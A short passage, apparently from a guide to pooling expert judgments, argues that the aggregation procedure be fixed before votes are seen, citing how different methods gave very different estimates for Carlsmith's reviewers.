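- The procedure, chosen before anyone sees the votes. This includes whether to start from the premises or the conclusion, how to pool probabilities, what to do with missing answers, and any cut-off for acceptance. Different methods gave very different estimates for Carlsmith's reviewers, so an organiser who chose the method afterwards could also choose the result.
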